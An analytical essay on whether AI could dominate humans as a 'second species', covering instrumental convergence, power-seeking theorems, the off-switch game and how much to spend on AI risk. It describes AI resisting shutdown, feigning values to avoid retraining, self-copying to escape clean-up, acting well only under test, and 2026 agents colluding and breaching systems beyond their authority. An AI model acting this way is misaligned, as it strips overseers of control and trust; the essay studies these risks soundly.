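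Alexander's prediction has done well so far. A single language model can now write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and METR's measurements show models completing much longer tasks than they could in 2021. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which is much harder to believe now.

But the details often fit Hanson's account. The specialist network beat Gato at Atari. Gemini needed recordings of people playing before it could play, and then lost some of its skill at science. Training in mathematics didn't help with tasks that depend on knowledge. We wouldn't expect any of these results if ability were one quantity that rose and fell as a whole.

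The two views can both be partly right, because a general learning method might work by acquiring thousands of specific tools. Hanson's idea of a mind would then describe the inside of a large language model quite well, while Alexander would be right about how to build one. They would still disagree about fields where nobody has collected data. Hanson would expect models to stay weak there until somebody supplies the missing tools, while Alexander would expect a bigger or better general model to do better there anyway.

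The Gemini figures are a small test of whether skill carries over. Moving to the larger model, without any training in games, more than doubled the success rate, from 3.2% to 7.0%. General ability therefore helped, but training aimed at games helped far more. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that general ability can matter more than this, if the model improved without much practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI could settle whether it did by disclosing what it trained the model on.

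The abilities of today's models are most uneven when the work is physical or success is hard to check. SIMA 2 is still poor at combat, which requires quick and precise control. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were better at the engineering in a research project than at judging its results.

Models also still learn far more slowly from experience than people do, as Alexander acknowledged in 2021. Someone new to ASKA learns the basics within a few tasks and remembers them the next day. A language model can use what happened earlier in the same session, but it usually needs more training to keep a new skill permanently, and for now people mostly decide when that training happens.

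## Whether greater ability leads to control

A system that learned new skills as fast as a person still wouldn't control anyone unless it acted to gain control or people gave it control. Humans came into conflict with gorillas because humans wanted land and food. The second species argument therefore works only if AI also wants things strongly enough to clash with people, and many critics see no reason why it would.

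### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American (*Don’t Fear the Terminator*, 2019) that intelligence didn't create the survival instinct in animals. Animals have that instinct because natural selection removed the ones that lacked it, and intelligence helped them act on it, as horns and claws did. AI never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador expect it to serve whatever goals people give it. Steven Pinker made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in Shermer, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, 2017).

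LeCun and Zador conclude from the behavior of other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear ranking, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either.

This is a fair point about rank within a species, but the second species argument is about the harm one species can do to another while pursuing its own goals. People cut down the forests where gorillas live because they want timber and farmland, and they need no urge to dominate gorillas to do it. The hunters who wiped out the mammoths may not even have known they were doing it. To answer the argument, critics would have to show that AI won't have far-reaching goals of any kind, which is much harder than showing that it won't be power-hungry.

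Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models are not selfish. An organism dies unless it keeps feeding and repairing itself, so evolution gave it ways to avoid harm in advance. An animal spits out a bitter berry, for example, because the taste is a warning of poison. A language model does nothing to keep itself running, and if the power fails, it just stops. Its goals come from its users, and companies keep the versions that users find useful. Heylighen thinks this makes models submissive, to the point of flattery.

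The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people use the word "goal" both for an animal's drives, which it can't set aside and which are tied to a sense of self, and for a program's narrow target, which depends on the context. A language model, for example, does nothing unless someone prompts it.

That describes chatbots well but AI agents less well. Companies now give agents tasks that take hours, and the agents choose most of the steps themselves. A reader replying to Boudry makes this point and expects agents to develop fairly stable goals as their tasks get longer.

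Training on human writing can also teach models both good and bad behavior. Heylighen argues that models pick up ordinary morality from it, since most authors write things their readers will accept. Bengio and colleagues warn that models could also pick up the human instinct for self-preservation, along with human moral flaws. Boudry accepts that models produce deceptive text, but calls it only the appearance of deception because the model has nothing to gain. This distinction makes little difference to the person affected, since an AI that imitates a blackmailer while it has access to somebody's email can send a real threat.

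### Could competition make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 paper that natural selection will shape AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument before criticizing it. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some of the differences affect how many successors they leave, and the successors inherit them. Hendrycks argues that AI systems competing in a market meet all three. Selection usually favors creatures that look after themselves, so he expects the most selfish and ruthless AIs to spread.

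Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so many breeds became meek. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people control it for AI. OpenAI's staff decided what to build when they made GPT-5, which didn't come from GPT-4 copying itself with small changes and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich don't claim this makes AI safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves without supervision, or "went feral", would be a grave danger.

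Biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with breeding is too reassuring. Farmers bred animals and plants for traits, such as milk yield, that had no effect on people's ability to control them. But companies select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes their April 2026 paper.

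In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that programmers have spent decades making chess computers stronger without making them harder to control. This is a weak example, because a chess program has no information about the people who run it. An AI that can write software and read about its own developers would have far more ways to evade control. Boudry's argument about who selects AI systems is more convincing. Millions of users with different tastes choose among them, much as many farmers and villagers bred dogs and crops, and companies retrain models that they catch misbehaving.

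But companies can retrain a model only to fix the failures they notice. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that people have to judge complex AI by its behavior, so they can easily miss rare disasters. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure (e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90). If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by behavior for thousands of years and knew nothing of genetics. However, breeders couldn't make a million copies of a dog they had misjudged, as companies can with a model.

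Control over AI that copies itself would also have to be nearly perfect, for the same reason that antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. Imagine a million rogue copies, 1% of which are good at hiding. A clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hiders:

- ordinary copies: 990,000 × 0.001 = 990 left
- hiders: 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 left

The clean-up has removed 99% of the copies, but 90% of those left are copies that hide, and their descendants will inherit the skill. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves onto other computers without authorization. They admit that evolution had not yet played a part in the copying.

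Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one with computer viruses, rather than a catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. In a footnote, he concedes that humans wiped out several large mammals, and explains this as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and "large and dumb animals". The second species argument is about exactly this kind of contest. He adds that feral AIs, unlike those human hunters, would have to compete with well-behaved AIs working for people. This could well reduce the risk, provided the well-behaved AIs are at least as capable as the feral ones and are in fact well behaved.

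Hendrycks's argument is therefore a good reason to keep AI from copying itself freely, but it doesn't show that competition among companies is already producing selfish AI.

### The same means for different goals

Instrumental convergence is a more common answer to the objection from evolved motives, and it doesn't involve evolution. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival. Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom also listed self-improvement and keeping one's present goals among these means, since an agent that lets others change its goals is less likely to achieve them. He combined this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

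Stuart Russell puts the idea in a line that Boudry quotes: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot values a delivered coffee at 1 and everything else at 0. There is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. It could disable its off switch first, at a cost in time and effort worth 0.01. Its expected results are:

- leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- disable the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

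The robot is more likely to achieve its goal if it disables its off switch, even though it doesn't fear death or want power. The same would be true if its goal were to make tea or cure malaria.

In this example, the claim holds only if the robot knows about the switch, can disable it, and cares about nothing except coffee. Even then, disabling the switch is worthwhile only if the chance of being switched off is greater than the expected loss from disabling it. If people would probably notice and scrap the robot, that loss could easily be more than 0.10, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone. A weak AI surrounded by careful people would have little reason to resist them, but this deterrent would weaken as the AI became more capable.

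Heylighen argues that no real agent could work out how to remove every obstacle to its goal. A chess player has about 30 possible moves on each turn and plays about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible games. The real world offers far more possibilities. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, floods, software bugs and every person alive, so it would never finish. He thinks intelligence works only because values narrow down what is worth considering, and that language models learn those values from people along with their knowledge. He therefore expects that a model planning a paperclip factory would be no more likely than a human engineer to suggest using human flesh.

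Chess programs play superbly without examining every possible game, which his argument about chess implies they couldn't do. Nor does an AI need a complete list of obstacles to recognize that people could switch it off. His point about learned values is better. Bostrom claimed only that an intelligent system can lack decent values, and models that learn both intelligence and values from the same text may usually end up with both. But developers now follow this training with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI would get the most reward, if it could manage it, by seizing control of whatever delivers the reward and then protecting itself so that the reward continues.

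### What the power-seeking theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this reasoning into a theorem. They modeled the world as a finite set of states, which an agent moves between by choosing actions. A reward function assigns each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. They defined an agent's power in a state as the most reward it could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

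The theorem, proved by Turner and colleagues, applies when one action leaves the agent with a copy of all the options that another action would leave, plus some extra. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, keeping the larger set of options is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions.

A simple case shows why. An AI can accept being switched off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among *n* other final states. It is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. The highest reward is equally likely to land on any of the *n* + 1 final states, so being switched off is best in only

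1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

of the shuffles. That is 25% if staying on leads to three final states and 1% if it leads to 99.

The mathematics is sound, but it depends on strong assumptions. The AI has to find the optimal policy, which real systems rarely do, and has to know exactly how its world works. In the simple case it also has to be patient, because an AI that cares mostly about the next few minutes would gain little from having more options next year.

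The biggest problem is that "most" in the theorem counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training an AI to accept being switched off succeeds nine times in ten, the chance that it accepts is 90%, even if few of the possible reward functions favor accepting. Turner himself argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training an AI with rewards doesn't generally produce one that tries to maximize reward.

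The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. An AI that prefers to keep its options open may seek only to stay switched on. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, asks in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that it would tend to leave less to chance, protect its present desires, and keep more choices for later. He finds no general tendency toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that the tendencies he did find only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

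These criticisms are valid against using the theorem as a forecast. They apply less to the coffee example, which doesn't rely on random goals. Companies build agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and being switched off is an obstacle for such an agent. Whether it resists depends on how well developers can train it to treat shutdown differently from other obstacles.

### Who holds the switch

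The largest difference from the gorilla case is that people can choose an AI's goals, test it before release and turn it off, though none of these methods is fully reliable.

Choosing an AI's goals is harder than it sounds, even in a simple game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to get the coin, but nobody could have told this from its training games, because it played well in them and either goal would have led to the same behavior.

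Russell and his colleagues have a proposal for the off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that a robot can have a reason to leave its switch alone if it is unsure what people want. Suppose the coffee robot now thinks there is a 10% chance that the coffee would do harm worth −5, perhaps because somebody has an allergy, and that people will switch it off in exactly those cases:

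- leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90
- disable the switch: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) − 0.01 = 0.39

The switch is useful to the robot because it prevents a mistake. It becomes less useful as the robot grows more certain of what people want, or comes to think that they often press the switch for no good reason. Nobody has shown how to reliably give a large language model this kind of uncertainty about what people want, but the result shows that a capable agent with goals needn't resist being switched off.

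People also have to be willing to use an off switch. Switching off a chess program costs nothing, but switching off a system that runs a hospital's records or a company's software could be very expensive, especially if rivals kept theirs running. The more useful AI becomes, the more reluctant people will be to turn it off, even if the AI never resists.

### Dogs, mothers and babies

Domestication is the best precedent for people shaping another creature's motives, and it can be quick. In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, and by the twentieth, 35% were. The foxes came from fur farms, so they may already have been partly tame. The effects of domestication can outlast human control. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs are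 still much friendlier to people than wolves are.

Belyaev's foxes became tame because he controlled which ones bred, and AI developers have the same kind of control. But every animal that people have domesticated was less intelligent than its breeders, and no fox could work out what Belyaev was looking for and pretend to be tame. Boudry and Friederich agree that an AI might do this, but they reply that it would have to be selfish already, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. However, instrumental convergence would give an unselfish AI the same motive to pretend. An AI that cared only about coffee would pretend to have other values if it expected developers to retrain it once they found out.

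Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI.

The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites this as evidence that AI could do harm long before it became more intelligent than people.

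A baby also controls much less than Hinton's comparison implies. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where they live and what it eats, and she has it vaccinated even if it screams. When their interests conflict, she decides the outcome, so she is dominant by the usual definition. The baby does well because she cares about it, which makes the comparison an example of the weaker party doing well without control.

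Mothers care for their babies because evolution favored those who did. If LeCun and Zador are right that AI has no drive to dominate because it never evolved one, then AI has no maternal instinct either, and developers would have to create one by training. They would also have to get the instinct right, since a parent who cares only about a child's safety might never let the child leave the house.

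### Intelligence is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish it from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people of 20,000 years ago but vastly more power, because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should concentrate on keeping AI's abilities from turning into power, using ordinary measures such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs.

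Human history supports the distinction between ability and power, but it also gives a reason to worry, because developers now train AI on the accumulated knowledge that eventually gave people power. An AI might also need less power of its own than the distinction suggests. Cortés's own men made up about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan, and the rest were Indigenous allies.

People may also hand over power by choice. *Instrumental succession* accepts that AI, for now, has only the goals people give it, but argues that the people in charge of a powerful AI will seek, on its behalf, the things that are useful for almost any goal. A company that wants its AI to accomplish more will buy it more computers, protect it from interruptions and help it improve. In this account, the drive for resources and survival begins in the company and gradually passes to the AI as it takes over the work, so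 the AI would not have to rebel to gain power.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, a 2023 opinion piece, describes how competition could encourage AI takeover. In its example, AI runs two countries where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One country spends its resources on keeping its people happy, and the other on technology and acquiring more resources. The country that neglects its people grows stronger, may take over its rival, and may eventually decide that it doesn't need people at all. The piece grants that AI may not want to dominate, but points out that people do, and that they would bring this desire to any partnership with AI.

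Governments could prevent such a race by agreement, and both arguments are speculative. But both arguments expose a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, which works only as long as people keep following it even when they lose money or an advantage over their rivals by doing so.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents went beyond their authority several times in 2026. In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests.

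These agents sought access that nobody had given them because it seemed useful for the task, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They didn't need evolved drives or any wish to rule to do this. The attack is evidence against Heylighen's claim that a model's learned values will filter out unacceptable steps toward a goal. It also shows that agents can gain power people haven't granted them, and that hundreds of agents can cooperate without permission, as Argentine ants do.

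None of this was an AI takeover. METR's account of the motive gives no sign that the agents wanted lasting control over anything, and they never came close to having it. OpenAI did not realize what had happened and move to contain them until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

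## Whether the precedents justify spending on AI risk now

Robin Hanson has argued for years that most of the work to prevent AI takeover should wait, even if takeover is possible. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he agreed that AI will eventually deserve a lot of effort, but said that "probably now isn't the right time".

### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson gives two general reasons for waiting. People will know more about the problem later, and money they don't spend now can grow in the meantime. His 2022 blog post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* argues that investing now would pay for far more analysis later. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $2.7 million in 20 years and $130 million in a century.

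Hanson also thinks useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant list how each pipe or support could fail, then change the design to prevent the worst combinations of failures. Most of those accidents never happen, but the engineers can imagine them because they have a design to examine. He compares working without a design to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction.

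Early work would make sense if AI arrived suddenly, in one place, and nobody could influence it afterward. People would then have to act beforehand, without knowing how long they had. Hanson thinks this is possible but unlikely, because most innovation comes in small steps. He expects many companies to sell AI systems of similar ability that improve gradually. If an AI that scheduled taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the company would notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do more damage, but human officers can stage coups too, and governments already know how to guard against them.

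Hanson doesn't want everyone to stop studying possible future problems, but he thinks 100 people is probably enough and even ten might be. He mainly objects that people who think seriously about the long-term future give so much of their attention to AI. He also worries about false alarms. For example, enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that the time has come to colonize space, so people may not listen when it really has. He suggests tracking AI progress so that people know when to start preparing in earnest.

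Robin Hanson ends his 2022 post by asking why anyone who doesn't expect sudden leaps would make AI risk a priority now. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* replies that Paul Christiano and many others expect fairly smooth progress and still fear AI coups, and that Hanson should say which of their premises is wrong.

### A century or a decade

If AI is two centuries away on average but depends on a single breakthrough, its 0.5% chance of arriving next year is high enough, in Hanson's view, to justify doing something. If AI needs several breakthroughs, one after another, the chance of an early arrival is much lower. Suppose it needs *k* equally difficult steps that take *M* years altogether on average. The chance of finishing them all within *t* years is

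1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!), where λ = *kt*/*M*

| Steps needed | Chance next year, if the average wait is 200 years | Chance within 20 years, if the average wait is 200 years | Chance within 20 years, if the average wait is 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.005% | 1.8% | 59% |
| 4 | Practically zero | 0.08% | 57% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 51% |

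Lumpiness matters enormously if AI is two centuries away on average, but very little if it is 20 years away. Hanson's case for waiting therefore depends heavily on his timeline. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, thinks his long timeline explains much of his disagreement with people who work on AI risk.

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He distrusted researchers' estimates of 40 or 50 years, because the same researchers gave much later dates for when most people would lose their jobs. He preferred to ask them how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, since they knew its unsolved problems well.

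He doesn't seem to have changed his mind much. In a 2024 debate, he still said that AGI could take a hundred years, judging by how slowly machines take over people's jobs.

Most current forecasts are much shorter. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Businesses would need time to adopt it, and he suggests ten years as a simple middle guess, about half as long as the personal computer took.

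The philosopher Toby Ord is more cautious. In a July interview with Wiblin (2026), he said that AI improving itself probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. He also said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but a decade is still far less than a century.

The slowest prominent forecast comes from a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the same chance that machines could fully take over every occupation only by 2116. Hanson noticed this inconsistency, and only the later date comes close to his estimate of a century. The researchers also answered before AI agents could do hours of programming on their own.

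Hanson could still be right if real jobs are much harder for AI than the tasks in tests. Wiblin considers the gap between tidy and messy work one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure this gap by having AI run simulated vending machines and a real café and shop, where it had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. However, the gap would have to be enormous to delay AGI by a century.

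Assuming a constant yearly chance also leaves out current evidence. In a comment on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Richard Y. Chappell argues that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade with surprisingly rapid progress and worried experts than before such signs appear or centuries after them. Another commenter replies that most of the ideas behind today's AI, including neural networks, are old, and that recent progress has come mainly from bigger models and more data. This supports Hanson's view that AI improves in small steps, but it doesn't show that AGI is far away.

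The timeline also affects whether it is better to invest the money or spend it now. At 5% a year, $1 million invested now would grow to $1.48 million by 2034. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the money becomes useless once AGI exists. On Alexander's forecast, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, so waiting until then reduces the money's expected value to $0.74 million. If AGI has only a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, the money has a 96% chance of still being useful in 2034, and waiting raises its expected value to $1.42 million.

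### What early work can do

*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers don't have to wait for a finished design. It lists problems they can already work on, such as how to make AI safe if developers build it with methods like today's, and whether to give AI goals of its own or only have it answer questions. It agrees with Hanson that there will be more to do later, but disagrees that there is little to do now. His comparison with the year 1000 also exaggerates the difficulty, because nobody was building an early version of a nuclear weapon then, whereas companies in 2019 were already training neural networks.

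Some decisions are easier to make early. If a line of research is likely to lead to AI that people can't control, researchers can drop it fairly easily while it is decades from success. But once someone has posted working code online, every government and company in the world would have to agree not to run it to prevent its use.

The LessWrong reply also explains how gradual progress could end badly. If AGI takes *N* years and making it safe takes *N* + 5, there will be five dangerous years even if AI improves smoothly. Accidents might get worse each year, and every fix might either fail or make the AI less useful. Some countries would regulate, and others would keep going, hoping smarter AI would solve the problem. This is the best answer to the question at the end of Hanson's 2022 post, because a warning helps only if people have time to act on it.

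The same reply rejects Hanson's use of citations as evidence that progress is smooth. Mathematicians tried for about a century to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about the shapes of spaces, until Grigori Perelman suddenly announced a proof in 2002. Yet citations in mathematics follow much the same pattern as in other fields. Citations can therefore look smooth even when a particular problem is solved without warning.

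Alexander answers Hanson's point about concrete designs in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He agrees that real examples of a problem help, but points out that researchers can create small, harmless versions of future problems. In one laboratory experiment, an AI learned to recognize when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the test, and went back to its faulty behavior afterward. The experiment harmed nobody and revealed a failure that would be serious in an AI that controlled weapons.

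He also suggests looking for cheap fixes that will help whatever AI turns out to be like. Programmers in 1970 could have predicted that storing years as two digits would cause trouble at the end of the century, even though they couldn't predict what computers would be like in 2000. Storing four digits from the start would have saved a lot of hurried rewriting in 1999. But memory was expensive in 1970, and programmers who put off the fix had a reason much like Hanson's.

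Building a field of research also takes time. Hanson argues for doing it only shortly before the field is needed, but this requires knowing when that will be. Suppose it takes 15 years to train enough researchers and find out which approaches work. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2034, the time to start was 2019, the year of his interview, whereas work could wait until 2100 if AGI is a century away.

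### Turning a precedent into a probability

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is the simplest way to turn a precedent into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next case as

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

One species has become far more intelligent than all the others, and it came to dominate them. That is one success in one case, so the chance that superintelligent AI would do the same is (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 67%.

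Most of that 67% comes from the rule's built-in assumption that, before any cases are observed, every possible success rate is equally likely. That assumption alone gives a 50% chance, and the human precedent raises it only to 67%. Someone who started at 1%, with as much confidence as 100 earlier cases would justify, would move only to 2 ÷ 101, or about 2%.

The human case isn't a random sample either. Only a dominant species would discuss its own dominance, so anyone who looks for a precedent of this kind is certain to find at least one success.

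Using introduced species as the reference class gives a much lower figure. By the tens rule, an imported species has only a 0.1% chance of becoming a pest. The result also depends on what counts as success:

| Reference class | What counts as success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Species far more intelligent than all others | Dominance over other animals | 67% |
| Imported vertebrates, at 50% per step | Becoming a pest | 12.5% |
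| Other imported organisms, at 25% per step | Becoming a pest | 1.6% |
| All imported species, by the tens rule | Becoming a pest | 0.1% |
| More than 37,000 established alien species | Lasting control over people | 0.003% |

The last figure comes from applying Laplace's rule to no successes in 37,000 cases. The highest probability in the table is more than 20,000 times the lowest. The precedents can support either figure, so they don't establish how likely AI takeover is.

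Averaging the classes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone gives a weight of *w* to the human case and the rest to the tens rule. The combined probability is

*w* × 67% + (1 − *w*) × 0.1%

which is about 0.8% if *w* is 1%, 7% if it is 10%, and 33% if it is 50%. The answer depends almost entirely on *w*, and nobody can find *w* by counting more species. It depends on whether AI resembles early humans in whatever made them dominant, which requires evidence about AI itself.

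Precedents still have some use in judging extreme estimates of the probability of AI takeover. Humans gained control over species that were there before them, but most introduced species have not, so an estimate of practically zero or close to 100% would need a good argument behind it.

In the same 2021 post, Alexander used forecasts instead of precedents. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 25%, and the chance that such a catastrophe would involve AI at 23%. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance of a catastrophe involving AI. These forecasters could be wrong too, but they could at least consider what AI systems were doing.

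### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) takes the size of the risk as given and asks how much Americans should pay to reduce it. US government agencies value saving a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the population.

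In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The extinction either happens at the end of a fixed period or doesn't happen at all. If people spend *x*, its probability is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. People keep spending until another dollar would do them more good as consumption.

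Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He ignores future generations. With these inputs, the model gives optimal spending of 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending per year, as a share of GDP |
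|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The period lasts 5 years | 16.9% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

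Optimal spending can fall when spending is more effective, because less money is needed to reduce the risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third, it was almost always zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

However, the baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own valuation. He calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would remove only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of a year's GDP, but would cost 158%, about four times as much.

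The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The March 2025 version measures the value of a life in years of consumption but measures spending in ten-year periods, so it counts ten years of spending as one. If both use ten-year periods, the same formula gives no spending at a 1% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, and 15.8% at a 10% risk.

This weakens the conclusion but doesn't reverse it for everyone. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones's risk covers only the next ten years, but those answers weren't limited to that period. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

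The precedents help little in choosing the risk to put into this formula. With the units corrected, the 67% risk from Laplace's rule, even though it comes from a single case, would justify spending more than a third of GDP every year, while the 0.1% risk from the tens rule would justify spending nothing. Both results assume that a takeover would kill everyone within ten years, which neither precedent shows.

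How well spending works is just as uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. Gilson (2026) reports that the risk Jones considers includes not only AI takeover but also people using AI to make a virus that kills everyone. Some of the best spending might therefore go to preventing pandemics, which would be useful even if AI never tried to take control.

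### What the money could do elsewhere

Current spending on AI safety is tiny compared with Jones's figures. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) argues in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* that the field gets less than a thousandth of what it should (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten). If it should get $290 billion a year, current spending is below about $290 million.

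This is only a rough guide. It comes from a pseudonymous forum post written with AI's help, and it gives $1.5 trillion as 8% of US GDP when the correct figure is about 5%. Any total also depends on whether it includes the safety teams inside AI companies, which rarely publish their budgets.

A simpler calculation can justify spending on this scale without Jones's model. The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending $290 million would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 12 million. Even if the risk were only 0.1%, removing a ten-thousandth of it would be enough.

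But the same calculation would justify many other projects, and nobody can measure a change of one in 12 million. Critics such as the philosopher Magnus Vinding, who argued in 2018 that altruists should perhaps not prioritize AI, object that money and talent spent on AI risk are lost to other causes. Showing that a project is worth its cost doesn't justify it if another would do more good.

Commenters on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* disagree about whether a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade justifies the current efforts of the effective altruism (EA) community, which tries to do the most good with limited resources. One points out that the answer also depends on the chance of AI arriving later and on the yearly risk from other causes. Suppose spending $100 million on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 10,000, but only if transformative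 AI arrives this decade. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected reduction is one in 100,000, and a nuclear disarmament project that lowered the risk by one in 50,000 would be twice as good. If the chance were 50%, the AI project would be better.

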